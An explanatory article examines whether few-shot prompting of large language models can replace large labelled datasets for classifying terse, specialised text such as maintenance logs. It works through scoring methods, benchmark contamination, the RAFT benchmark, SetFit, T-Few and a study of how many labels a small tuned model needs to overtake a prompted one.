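# Whether few-shot prompting can replace large labelled datasets for classifying sparse, domain-specific text

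## What few-shot prompting is and what it is said to replace

Text classification means sorting texts into predefined categories, for example court opinions by legal issue, hospital notes by diagnosis or repair records by type of fault. Until a few years ago, building a good classifier usually meant paying people to label thousands of texts and then training a model on them. Few-shot prompting instead uses a large language model that has already been trained on enormous amounts of general text. The user writes an instruction, adds a handful of labelled examples and asks the model for the category of a new text. Supporters argue that this makes the large labelled dataset unnecessary. The saving would be greatest in specialised fields, where texts are terse and full of jargon and only a mechanic, a lawyer or a physician can label them correctly. However, general training is also least likely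 to have prepared the model for those fields.

### Training a classifier on labelled examples

An entry in an aircraft maintenance log might read "L/H ENG #2 CYL RKR CVR GSKT SEEPING". A mechanic would understand that the gasket on a rocker cover of the left engine is letting oil through. If the workshop files every entry under leak, crack or missing (for a missing part), this one belongs under leak, although the word "leak" does not occur in it. This example is invented, but real entries look much the same. *MaintNet* (Akhbardeh, Desell and Zampieri, 2020) presents a collection of logbooks in which one aviation entry reads "#3 FWD PUSH ROD TUBE GSK LEAKING @ EGNINE" (the misspelling is in the original).

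The conventional approach is supervised classification. Mechanics assign several thousand old entries to categories, and each entry with its category is a labelled example. An engineer sets some of these aside for testing and uses the rest to fine-tune a pretrained model. In fine-tuning, a program feeds the model the entries in batches, compares its output with the assigned categories, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the correct category more probable. With enough examples, the model learns to associate "GSKT" and "SEEPING" with leak. The engineer then runs the tuned model on the test entries and counts the errors. The tuned model is often small and does only this job.

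Labels are the expensive part of training a text classifier. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. The aviation maintenance logbook in MaintNet has 6,169 entries in total, and Akhbardeh and colleagues point out that most logbooks of this kind have no category labels.

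### How a prompt yields a prediction

Few-shot prompting leaves out the training. Everything the model receives about the task is in its input, which for the workshop might look like this:

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Assign the maintenance entry to one category: leak, crack or missing. |
| Demonstration | Entry: OIL DRIPPING FROM SUMP PLUG. Category: leak |
| Demonstration | Entry: BAFL SPLIT AT SCREW HOLE. Category: crack |
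| Demonstration | Entry: COWL SCREW NOT FOUND ON PREFLT. Category: missing |
| Text to classify | Entry: L/H ENG #2 CYL RKR CVR GSKT SEEPING. Category: |

The labelled examples in the prompt are called demonstrations. If the prompt has an instruction but no demonstrations, the method is called zero-shot prompting. Neither method changes the model's weights, so demonstrations affect the output only while they are in the prompt.

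A language model computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible continuation is. After the final "Category:" it therefore has a probability for "leak", for "crack", for "missing" and for every other word in its vocabulary. To turn this into a classification, the user compares only the category names and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one. If $I$ is the instruction, $D$ the demonstrations, $x$ the new text and $c$ a category name, then

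$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{P(c \mid I, D, x)}{\sum_{c'} P(c' \mid I, D, x)}$$

where the sum runs over all the categories. Say the model gives "leak" a probability of 0.42, "missing" 0.12 and "crack" 0.06. These add up to 0.60. Dividing each by 0.60 gives 0.70 for leak, 0.20 for missing and 0.10 for crack, and the prediction is leak.

The other 0.40 went to words outside the list, such as "seepage" or "gasket". This can distort the result, because a category with many synonyms loses probability to them. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by listing the permitted answers in the prompt, as the instruction above does. Category names of unequal length can also distort the result, because the probability of a longer name is a product of more factors, each below one. For most multiple-choice tasks, Brown and colleagues compensated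 for length by comparing the likelihood per token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

The model may also favour some category names because they are common words. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave an early model, GPT-3, a set of texts spread evenly over 14 topics, and it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". To correct for this, they ran the same prompt with an empty entry such as "N/A" to measure which categories the model favoured when there was nothing to classify. If the workshop's prompt returned 0.50 for leak, 0.30 for missing and 0.20 for crack on "N/A", dividing the earlier scores by these figures would give 1.40, 0.67 and 0.50. When these are rescaled to sum to 1, leak drops from 0.70 to about 0.55 but still has the highest score. The choice and order of the demonstrations can also shift the scores, and a separate test is needed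 to check whether a score of 0.70 really means being right 70% of the time (calibration).

Researchers still score models this way when they have access to the probabilities. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) used the answer word with the highest log-probability as the prediction for each model they ran themselves. Some commercial services return only text, so the prediction is the category name the model writes.

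It is unclear whether demonstrations teach the model a new task or only help it recognise one it learned in pretraining. Brown and colleagues left the question open when they introduced the method at scale. This matters for specialised text because, if demonstrations mostly trigger recognition, three of them will do little for a task unlike anything in the training data.

### Where the idea came from

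The idea that prompting could replace task-specific training became prominent in 2020 with GPT-3, a model from OpenAI with 175 billion weights. Brown and colleagues tested it on more than two dozen datasets without changing its weights, usually with between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as its input could hold. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 71.2% with many, above fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. On ANLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3 did little better than chance. Brown and colleagues cautioned that few-shot results had so far been much worse than those of the best fine-tuned models.

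GPT-3 was much weaker without demonstrations than with them, partly because a bare instruction looked unlike most of the text it had trained on. Instruction tuning followed in 2021. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on 62 existing datasets, each rewritten as tasks with a plain-language instruction, and tested it on types of task they had kept out of the training. The model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. When they repeated the training without the instructions, performance on new tasks was substantially worse, so the instructions contributed to the improvement.

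This history complicates the idea that labels have become unnecessary. FLAN learned to follow instructions from datasets that people had already labelled, with up to 30,000 training examples taken from each. The workshop that prompts such a model doesn't have to label a large dataset itself, but it benefits from the many labels others made for other tasks. How far that benefit carries over to aircraft gaskets has to be tested.

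Both papers are now dated, and prompted models have improved greatly since. In November 2026 Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reported that Qwen3.8-27B, an open model given only an instruction, got 75.2% of ANLI right. An older and much smaller model that had been fine-tuned on ANLI and three related datasets got 56.1%. So a prompted model can beat a fine-tuned one on at least one well-known task in ordinary English, though sparse, specialised text is a harder case.

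### Three kinds of sparseness

"Sparse" can refer to the text, to the labels or to the category, and each shortage causes a different difficulty.

A text is sparse when it gives the classifier little information. The entries in MaintNet's car maintenance file average about seven tokens and those in its aviation maintenance file about twelve. At that length, every abbreviation and unstated assumption matters. A prompted model has an advantage because it can use general knowledge to interpret the few words, but it may also rely on that knowledge when the text does not support any label. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) examines this with short texts about 995 well-known people. Some of the texts contradict the person's real attributes, and others omit them. Models can then label from what they remember about the name, which makes a sparse text look more informative than it is. A one-sentence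 reminder that the person might be a namesake removed the effect but made gender labelling somewhat worse.

Labels are scarce when few people have the time or expertise to produce them, or when the texts are confidential. Few-shot prompting is meant to reduce the number of labelled texts needed for training, but testing how well the prompted model works still requires them.

A category is sparse when it seldom occurs. If one entry in a hundred reports a crack, a mechanic has to read about 5,000 entries to find 50 cracks, and a random sample of 200 will contain about two. This makes a classifier harder to train and test. A prompt with three demonstrations, one for each category, needs only one example of a crack, but it doesn't show the model how rare cracks are.

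Few-shot prompting also depends on what the model saw in pretraining. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe web-scale training text as steeply uneven, with most pieces of knowledge appearing only rarely. Specialist shorthand is even less well represented, because people write it in private records. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, compared hospital notes with pretraining collections. The abbreviation AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable") occurs 10,766 times in one hospital's discharge notes. They estimated that Dolma, a public pretraining collection of 2.3 trillion tokens, has 12 documents from which a model could learn its meaning, and that two other collections have none. Across 100 such terms, frequency in the notes was almost unrelated to frequency in Dolma (a rank correlation of 0.15). On a separate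 set of clinical acronyms, models did better on the meanings that were more common in their training data.

Some prompted models handle jargon well. In the same tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, explained 96% of the 100 terms correctly and was the only one to get AVSS right, while the smallest LLaMA model explained 54% correctly. Larger models learn rarer terms, and today's models are far stronger than any of those tested. The categories may be a more lasting difficulty, because they depend on local conventions that models can't learn from web text, such as whether this workshop files a loose screw under "missing". A sentence in the instruction or one good demonstration might be enough to convey such a convention.

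### The two claims

The replacement claim is that a model prompted with a few labelled examples predicts as reliably as one trained on a large labelled set. To test it, both models have to classify the same unseen texts. The claim fails for a task if the trained model is better by more than chance variation would explain, or if the prompted model does well on average but poorly on a category that matters. A fair comparison also counts every labelled example available, including those used to choose a prompt, as part of the label budget. Brown and colleagues, for example, sometimes tried several numbers of demonstrations on a separate labelled set and kept the number that worked best. Those labels count even though they never appear in the prompt, because someone had to produce them.

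The claim about data is that quality and applicability matter more than quantity. High-quality labels are correct and consistent, so that two similar entries do not end up in different categories because two mechanics had different habits. Applicable labels are made for this task and these texts. Ten thousand labelled car repairs are less applicable to the aircraft log than three hundred labelled aircraft entries, and aircraft entries labelled by urgency do not help much with sorting them into leaks and cracks. The claim fails wherever a large set of careless or borrowed labels produces a better classifier than a small, careful set made for the task.

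Some evidence suggests that both properties can matter a great deal. *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2025) cites a case from wind power in which two expert organisations independently labelled the same maintenance data. For some parts of the turbine, the failure rates calculated from their labels differed by more than 300%, and the operator could not have worked out which rate to trust by collecting more labels of the same kind.

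*The record is part of the task* (Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) addresses applicability with a study of 5,792 cockpit display repairs, each documented in three separate notes: the customer's complaint, the technician's diagnosis and the record of the repair. The researchers kept the repairs, the labels and the training procedure fixed and changed only which note the classifier received. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.33 to 0.91. Switching from the complaint to the diagnosis alone raised it by 0.46, far more than any change of model they tried. However, the diagnosis contains facts that nobody knew when the customer wrote the complaint, so a classifier built on it cannot be used to order parts before the unit arrives. The experiment shows that a fairly large dataset can be unsuitable for a task, but it does not show whether applicability matters more than quantity,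 because the number of labels never varied.

### Scoring a classifier when categories are unequal

The score in that study was macro-F1, and the reason for using it is easiest to see with an example. Suppose a mechanic has labelled 100 test entries: 80 leaks, 15 missing parts and 5 cracks. A classifier that answers "leak" every time is right on 80% of them and useless. A second classifier produces these results:

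| Mechanic's label | Predicted leak | Predicted missing | Predicted crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak (80) | 72 | 6 | 2 |
| Missing (15) | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Crack (5) | 1 | 0 | 4 |

It is right on 88 entries, which by accuracy makes it only slightly better than the useless one.

The F1 score for a category is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either one is low. Precision is the share of the predictions of that category that are right, which for crack is 4 out of 6, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the true cases that the classifier finds, which for crack is 4 out of 5, or 0.80. F1 is 0.73 for crack, 0.73 for missing and 0.92 for leak. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three, 0.79, so the five cracks count as much as the eighty leaks. The classifier that always answers "leak" has an F1 of 0.89 on leaks and zero on the other two categories, so its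 macro-F1 is 0.30.

With only five cracks in the test set, missing one more lowers recall on that category by 20 points, and macro-F1 falls noticeably because it weights every category equally. Small differences in macro-F1 therefore mean very little when the test set is small and some categories are rare.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. The classifier and the mechanic agree on 88% of the entries. The mechanic chose leak 80% of the time and the classifier 76% of the time, so if each had handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on leak in 0.80 × 0.76, or 60.8%, of cases. Adding the corresponding figures for missing (2.7%) and crack (0.3%) gives a chance agreement of 63.8%. Kappa is the part of the remaining room that they actually filled:

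$$\kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.638}{1 - 0.638} \approx 0.67$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The classifier that always answers "leak" scores 0. Kappa is also useful for measuring agreement between two people. If two mechanics reach only 0.67 with each other, a classifier that reaches 0.90 with one of them has largely learned that mechanic's habits.

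### Test texts the model has already met

All these scores are reliable only if the test texts are new to the model. This is hard to guarantee for a prompted model, because its pretraining data may include the benchmark used to test it. A model that has already absorbed the answers will appear to have learned the task from the few demonstrations in its prompt. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, distinguish two forms of the problem. The pretraining data may contain the test texts with their labels, or it may contain other labelled examples of the same task, so that the model has seen more examples than the prompt contains. They tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets and found that models were much more likely to beat a baseline of always guessing the most common category when a dataset was older than the model's training data. Those models date from 2020 to 2023, so the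 results are weak evidence about current ones.

The problem persists, as Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) showed in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. They removed every example of one category from the prompt, then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to label only items from that category. A method that learns only from the prompt cannot know that the category exists, so it must score zero, as eight conventional methods did. Claude recovered the original labels of two famous datasets almost perfectly. The datasets were tables of measurements, not texts, but the check is not specific to tables.

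Exposure does not always inflate a score, however. Brown and colleagues looked for overlaps between GPT-3's training data and its benchmarks. In a quarter of the benchmarks, they flagged more than half of the examples, but on most benchmarks, removing the flagged examples hardly changed the result. In several reading tests, the training data had included the passages but not the questions and answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis likewise found no sign that models coped better with damaged sentences when the source text was in their training data. The models were exploiting cues in the benchmark's wording, such as negations that revealed the answer. Such cues inflate scores even without exposure, and tuned models benefit from them too.

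Results on an old public benchmark are therefore weaker evidence for few-shot prompting than results on texts that could not have been in the training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote 368 new test items for this purpose, most of them built around Wikipedia and news sentences that appeared after 1 September 2026. Private hospital notes and company maintenance logs are often absent from training data already because few of them reach the web. For the same reason, their shorthand is rare in pretraining data.

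## RAFT: eleven practical tasks with fifty labelled examples each

RAFT (Real-world Annotated Few-shot Tasks) is a benchmark of eleven classification tasks that people had a practical reason to do. In *RAFT*, Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) tested whether language models could take over classification work usually given to research assistants. Every method got the same fifty labelled examples per task. The results are weak evidence about current models because they date from 2021 and 2022. They are still useful because the methods that performed best needed few labels but did train on them.

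### Tasks from real use

Few-shot benchmarks of the time mostly used tasks that researchers had picked to expose models' weaknesses or to study particular abilities. Some labelled the categories 0 and 1 instead of giving them descriptive names that a prompted model could use. Alex and colleagues looked for datasets in which correct labels had practical value, and they kept categories of very unequal size. They left out tasks that a web search would solve, such as judging political statements that a fact-checking site had already rated.

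The table gives the scores of GPT-3 and of crowd workers as macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Task | What the classifier decides | Categories | Test texts | GPT-3 | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | Does a sentence from a medical case report concern an adverse drug effect? | 2 | 5,000 | 68.6 | 83.0 |
| Banking queries | What does the customer want? | 77 | 5,000 | 29.9 | 60.7 |
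| Impact statements | Does a research paper's statement mention a harmful application? | 2 | 150 | 67.9 | 85.7 |
| Reading level | Is a news article elementary, intermediate or advanced? | 3 | 516 | 43.1 | 64.6 |
| Overruling | Does a legal sentence nullify an earlier decision? | 2 | 2,350 | 93.7 | 91.7 |
| Semiconductor research | Is the organisation a university, a company or a research institute? | 3 | 449 | 76.9 | 90.8 |
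| Review screening | Does a paper belong in a review of research on charitable giving? | 2 | 2,243 | 51.6 | 46.8 |
| AI safety | Does a paper belong in a bibliography of AI safety research? | 2 | 1,639 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| Terms of service | Is a clause potentially unfair to consumers? | 2 | 5,000 | 57.4 | 62.7 |
| Hate speech | Does a tweet attack immigrants or women? | 2 | 2,966 | 52.6 | 72.2 |
| Complaints | Does a tweet contain a complaint? | 2 | 3,399 | 82.1 | 89.7 |

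RAFT uses fifty examples because users of Elicit, a research tool with a text classifier, were willing to label about that many when they had a few thousand texts to sort. The fifty are a random sample, because someone who has not yet labelled the texts cannot easily pick a balanced set. The banking task has 77 kinds of query, so at least 27 have no labelled example. Each task also includes the instructions that human labellers received. For the terms-of-service task, these describe eight types of clause and when each counts as unfair.

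Anyone could download the test texts, but without their labels. Competitors uploaded their predicted categories to a leaderboard at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The leaderboard scored them automatically against the hidden labels, but only once a week, so that nobody could work out the answers by submitting many small variations. However, the labels for nine of the eleven datasets were available elsewhere online. Alex and colleagues discouraged competitors from looking for them.

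### Where GPT-3 failed

Alex and colleagues gave GPT-3 an instruction, between 5 and 50 demonstrations and the text to classify. To choose the number of demonstrations for each task, they held back one of the fifty examples, predicted its label from the others, and repeated this for every example. For each new text, they used a similarity search to pick the demonstrations closest to it.

One baseline was AdaBoost, an older technique, trained on the same fifty examples. It combined 100 small decision trees that used only counts of words and short phrases. The human baseline came from crowd workers, who saw the same instructions and examples. Five workers labelled each text in a random sample of 100 per task (200 for review screening), and their most common label was used as the human answer.

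Averaged over the eleven tasks, the crowd workers scored 73.5, GPT-3 62.7 and AdaBoost 51.4. Always guessing the most common category scored 33.1. Two smaller prompted models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, did worse than AdaBoost. GPT-3 scored only 29.2 without labelled examples in its prompt, so the examples improved its score a great deal.

GPT-3 fell furthest behind on the banking queries. Many of the 77 categories had no example, and the list of their names took up much of the 2,048-token prompt. The token limit also hurt GPT-3 on long texts. In the reading-level task, only one or two complete news articles would have fitted, so Alex and colleagues had to shorten them. The hate speech texts are tweets, so length cannot explain the poor result there. That task defines hate speech narrowly, excluding offensive language and hatred of other groups. Alex and colleagues also mistakenly used 50 demonstrations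 for it, although 25 had worked better in their trials.

Review screening was difficult because few of the papers belonged in the review. A classifier that rejects every paper scores 49.3, which implies that only about 3% belonged, so a random sample of fifty would contain one or two. GPT-3 scored barely higher than that classifier, and without demonstrations it scored 2.7, the same as a classifier that accepts every paper.

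GPT-3 beat the crowd workers on overruling and AI safety, two of the four tasks that Alex and colleagues classed as needing expertise. However, the workers were not experts, so these results do not show that GPT-3 can match a lawyer or a safety researcher.

### SetFit: training on pairs

Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*, used the fifty labelled examples for training instead. Their method, SetFit, uses no prompt and starts from a sentence encoder, a small pretrained model that turns each text into a list of numbers (a vector) and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.

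The encoder first goes through contrastive training. A program draws pairs of labelled texts and gives each pair a target of 1 if the two share a category and 0 if they do not. In the aircraft workshop, "OIL DRIPPING FROM SUMP PLUG" and "CYL RKR CVR GSKT SEEPING" would get a 1, because both are leaks. The program adjusts the encoder's weights so that the cosine similarity of the two vectors moves towards the target. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After training, the vectors for leaks are close together and away from those for cracks. Fifty texts can form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 different pairs, which provides far more training examples than the fifty texts alone. By default, SetFit samples 80 pairs for a task with two categories.

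The encoder next converts the original fifty texts into vectors for training a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier that gives each number in a vector a weight for each category. The encoder then converts each new text into a vector, and the regression returns its category.

SetFit scored 66.9 on RAFT with a 110-million-parameter encoder and 71.3 with a 355-million-parameter one. The larger model scored 8.6 points higher than GPT-3 despite being about one five-hundredth of its size.

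### T-Few: small additions to a large model

In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) left a large language model's weights unchanged and trained a very small number of added ones. Their method, T-Few, starts from T0, a model with 11 billion weights. Like FLAN, T0 had already been trained on many labelled datasets rewritten as instructions.

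T-Few leaves T0's weights alone and inserts sets of multipliers into each layer. If $x$ is the list of intermediate numbers that a layer computes and $l$ is a list of learned multipliers, the layer passes on

$$l \odot x = (l_1x_1,\; l_2x_2,\; \ldots,\; l_dx_d)$$

Some multipliers act on attention, the step in which the model relates the words of its input to one another, and others act on the processing that follows. All of them start at 1, so the model initially behaves as it did without them. Training then adjusts them to strengthen the signals that help with the task and weaken the rest. The multipliers take up 4.2 megabytes, while T0 takes up 41.5 gigabytes.

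Liu and colleagues first trained the multipliers on T0's collection of datasets. For each RAFT task, they then trained them for another 1,000 steps, using eight examples per step, so each of the fifty labelled texts came up about 160 times. Each step made the correct category name more probable and the wrong ones less probable, with a correction for differences in name length. Training on one dataset took about half an hour on a single graphics processor and cost about $2. They used the same settings for every task except the banking queries, where the 77 category names needed too much memory, so they dropped the part of the training that penalises wrong names.

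T-Few scored 75.8, the first result above the crowd workers' 73.5. It scored 69.5 on the banking queries and 75.0 on the terms of service, well ahead of both GPT-3 and the workers. It did poorly on hate speech, with 58.6, and on review screening, with 50.8.

### Few labels, with and without training

| Method | Use of the fifty labels | Model weights | RAFT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Few | Trains added multipliers | 11 billion | 75.8 |
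| Crowd workers | Read them as examples | n/a | 73.5 |
| SetFit, larger | Trains an encoder and a classifier | 355 million | 71.3 |
| SetFit, smaller | Trains an encoder and a classifier | 110 million | 66.9 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | Puts 5 to 50 in the prompt | 175 billion | 62.7 |
| AdaBoost | Trains decision trees | n/a | 51.4 |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | None | 175 billion | 29.2 |

The RAFT results show that needing few labels and needing no training are separate advantages, though people often treat them as one. SetFit and T-Few needed no more labels than GPT-3, but both changed or added weights. All three could make good use of fifty labels because they were pretrained. Prompting saved the user a training run, which by 2022 was already short and cheap.

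T-Few and GPT-3 also start from different models, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of training. Liu and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison on a separate group of public tasks. T0's accuracy was 66.9% with an instruction alone, and T-Few's training on 20 to 70 examples per task raised it to 72.4%. Adding demonstrations to T0's prompt lowered its accuracy, probably because its earlier training had used instructions without demonstrations.

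RAFT also leaves the replacement claim largely untested, since no method in it had thousands of labels. It therefore can't show how many labels a tuned model needs to match a prompted one. Tunstall and colleagues did compare small and large training sets on five public datasets. SetFit averaged 62.3 with eight labels per category and 75.3 with 64, while ordinary fine-tuning of a larger model on all the training data reached 84.8. Even with a good few-shot method, the value of more labels depended on the task. With 64 labels per category, SetFit was 2 points behind the fully fine-tuned model on customer reviews and 16 behind on tweets sorted by emotion.

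### The labels that choose the prompt

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected that many results reported as few-shot relied on many more labelled examples. A researcher might try twenty prompts on 1,000 labelled texts and report the best one as a result from five examples, when it actually used 1,005. Perez and colleagues argued that such a system should be compared with a conventional classifier given the same number of labels, since the researcher could have trained on the extra ones.

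To see how much the hidden labels helped, Perez and colleagues gave nine models five labelled examples and an average of twelve candidate prompts for each of 41 fact-recall tasks. They then chose a prompt for each task using only the five examples. The chosen prompts scored, on average, 5 to 7 points below the best available ones. For the largest GPT-3 model, this method picked the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Raising the number of examples to 40 on the smaller models did not consistently improve the results. On three sentence-classification tasks, the chosen prompts again usually fell short of the best. Part of the gap may be luck, because they identified the best prompt by its score on the test examples.

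Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that users don't need to find the best prompt. Their method, PET, rewrites each text as a sentence with a gap for the category name and fine-tunes a separate model for each of several wordings. The models together label a pool of unlabelled texts, and a final classifier trains on those labels. On three public datasets, with 10 or 100 labelled examples, PET beat even the best single wording, and four wordings worked almost as well as 23. PET also scored 69.6 on RAFT, where no extra labels were available for tuning.

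This is a good answer for PET, but PET relies on fine-tuning. It is less help to someone who writes one prompt for a fixed model and can't tell whether that prompt is poor. Schick and Schütze had also chosen their settings using public datasets with plenty of test labels, so some of the labelling behind their result was done for other datasets.

### How many labels a test needs

Even a user who guesses the right prompt at once has to check it. If a classifier gets a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen test texts right, the 95% margin of error is approximately

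$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 90% accuracy and 100 test labels, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09/100), or about 6 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between 84% and 96%. With 1,000 labels the margin shrinks to about 2 points. A 1-point margin takes nearly 3,500 labels, because halving the margin requires four times as many.

Testing takes even more work when a category is rare. To measure a recall of about 90% on cracks to within 6 points, the workshop needs 100 entries that report a crack. If one entry in a hundred reports one, the workshop has to read about 10,000 entries to find them.

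RAFT's figures show how misleading a small sample can be. With the settings that Alex and colleagues went on to use, GPT-3 scored 71.8 in trials on the fifty labelled hate speech tweets and 52.6 on the 2,966 hidden tweets. The margin of error for fifty texts at that level is about 12 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop, but nobody could have predicted it from the fifty labels.

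The same arithmetic makes T-Few's 2.3-point lead over the crowd workers less certain. The workers were scored on only 100 texts for most tasks. Treating F1 scores as accuracies, which is a rough approximation, gives the workers' average a margin of error of about 2.4 points, slightly more than T-Few's lead.

Prompting does not reduce any of this, so a system with five demonstrations may still need a test set of 1,000.

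### When the comparison stopped

On 5 September 2022 the entry Yiwise led the leaderboard with 76.8, a point ahead of T-Few. Ought, the non-profit behind the leaderboard, last updated it on 26 November 2023, and the latest change to the *raft-leaderboard* files added a maintenance message. A user reported a fault in July 2024 (zhiminy, 2024, *The leaderboard is broken*), and the page still showed an error in 2026.

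There seems to be no published RAFT score for a model from 2025 or 2026 to compare with these. *CAOS* (2026) uses the benchmark's fifty labelled examples, but with Llama2-7B, a model from 2023. It also measures something different, because its method returns a set of categories for each text, which is meant to be small but still include the right one 90% of the time.

Current models would probably do much better than GPT-3, if only because fifty complete news articles now fit into a prompt. But their scores would be hard to interpret, because they may have been trained on the public labels for nine of the tasks.

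## The break-even study: how many labels a small tuned model needs

RAFT stopped at fifty labels per task, so it could not show how many more a small tuned model needs to beat a large prompted one. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2025) measured this in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* by training small models on more and more labels until they outscored the large prompted ones. Their main result is about 100 labels, but the number ranged from 30 to 9,000 on individual datasets and often doubled or tripled once they accounted for random variation in training.

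### Training sets from ten labels to thousands

Four of the eight datasets have two categories. In SST2 the classifier decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive, in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical, in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in BoolQ whether the answer to a question about a passage is yes or no. The other four are AG News (four news topics), TREC (six kinds of question), SNIPS (seven kinds of request to a voice assistant) and DBPedia (fourteen kinds of encyclopedia subject).

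Pecher and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing and a fifth for validation. They drew training sets from the rest, starting with about ten labels and increasing the number until they used all of them. They fine-tuned two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, on these sets, and prompted six general models without training them (Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and GPT-4o mini). For few-shot prompting, they reported the best score each model had reached with the labels available so far. The number of demonstrations used to reach that score varied, from two in some cases to a hundred in others. All scores are macro-F1.

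A model trained on fifty labels may do well or badly depending on which fifty it gets. Pecher and colleagues therefore repeated every fine-tuning experiment 100 times and the others 20 times, except those with GPT-4o mini, which they ran only 10 times to save money. Each repeat used a new division of the data, new labelled examples in a new order and, for few-shot prompting, new demonstrations.

### Two break-even points

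The first break-even point is the number of training labels at which the tuned model's average score passes the prompted model's. The second takes the spread between repeats into account. If $\mu$ is the mean score over the repeats, $\sigma$ its standard deviation, $T$ the tuned model and $P$ the prompted one, the second point is the smallest number of labels at which

$$\mu_T - \sigma_T > \mu_P + \sigma_P$$

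so a poor run of the tuned model still beats a good run of the prompted one.

Suppose the aircraft workshop's prompted model averages 80 points with a standard deviation of 3, and the workshop gets these (invented) results from fine-tuning:

| Training labels | Mean score | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76 | 5 | 71 |
| 200 | 82 | 4 | 78 |
| 400 | 85 | 3 | 82 |
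| 800 | 87 | 2 | 85 |

The average rises from 76 at 100 labels to 82 at 200, so a straight line between them reaches 80, the first break-even point, at 100 + 100 × 4/6, or about 167 labels. The second break-even point is where the last column reaches 80 + 3 = 83, a third of the way from 400 to 800 labels, or about 533.

The difference matters to anyone who trains a model only once. At the first break-even point, a single training run has a roughly even chance of beating the prompted model. At the second point, if the scores follow a bell curve and the runs are independent, the tuned model would still do worse between 8% and 16% of the time, depending on how the two spreads compare.

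### What the average of 100 hides

The table shows how many labels fine-tuning needed to overtake each alternative. The first number in each cell is the break-even point on average scores, and the second allows for variance. "None" means the full training set was not enough. Pecher and colleagues used the best model of each kind for each dataset.

| Dataset | Categories | Zero-shot prompting | Few-shot prompting | Instruction-tuned model |
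|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | 7 | 30 / 40 | 50 / none | 40 / none |
| DBPedia | 14 | 40 / 40 | 50 / 100 | 100 / 500 |
| TREC | 6 | 30 / 50 | 250 / 600 | 200 / 900 |
| AG News | 4 | 40 / 60 | 300 / 800 | 2,500 / none |
| MRPC | 2 | 350 / 500 | 375 / 700 | 750 / 1,750 |
| CoLA | 2 | 350 / 700 | 500 / none | 1,800 / none |
| BoolQ | 2 | 4,250 / 6,000 | 5,000 / none | 5,000 / 7,500 |
| SST2 | 2 | 350 / 900 | 9,000 / 20,000 | 20,000 / none |

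Only SNIPS and DBPedia have a few-shot break-even point at or below 100. Across the eight datasets, the mean is about 1,940 and the median about 340. The figure of 100 appears to come from pooling scores over all models and datasets, including weak prompted models. The most similar task in the table is a better guide for planning a labelling budget than this pooled figure.

The break-even point varies even more when counted in labels per category, from about 4 on DBPedia to 4,500 on SST2. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) compared few-shot prompting with SetFit and another tuned method, and found that prompting's advantage was concentrated at three or fewer labelled examples per category. That range is close to the break-even point on DBPedia but far below the one on SST2.

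Allowing for variance raised the number of labels needed by 100% to 200% on average. On AG News, it rose from 300 to 800, an increase of 167%. The average can't include the three datasets on which fine-tuning never reached the second few-shot point. One of them is SNIPS, which had some 15,000 labels available. LLaMA-3 with demonstrations did about as well there as the tuned models, so the result is closer to a tie than to a failure of fine-tuning. When performance is this close, the choice may depend on computation. Pecher and colleagues estimated that training and testing a small model took less than a tenth of the computation of few-shot prompting with LLaMA-2.

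### Why sentiment took thousands of labels

The break-even point depends on how quickly the tuned model is still improving when its score meets the prompted model's. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary fine-tuning of a larger version of RoBERTa reached 92.85% accuracy on SST2 with 512 training labels and 94.15% with 8,192, so sixteen times as many labels added 1.3 points. If accuracy rose in a straight line between the two, the tuned model would need about 1,400 labels to match a prompted model that scored 93% and about 7,300 to match one that scored 94%, a difference of nearly 6,000 labels for one point of accuracy.

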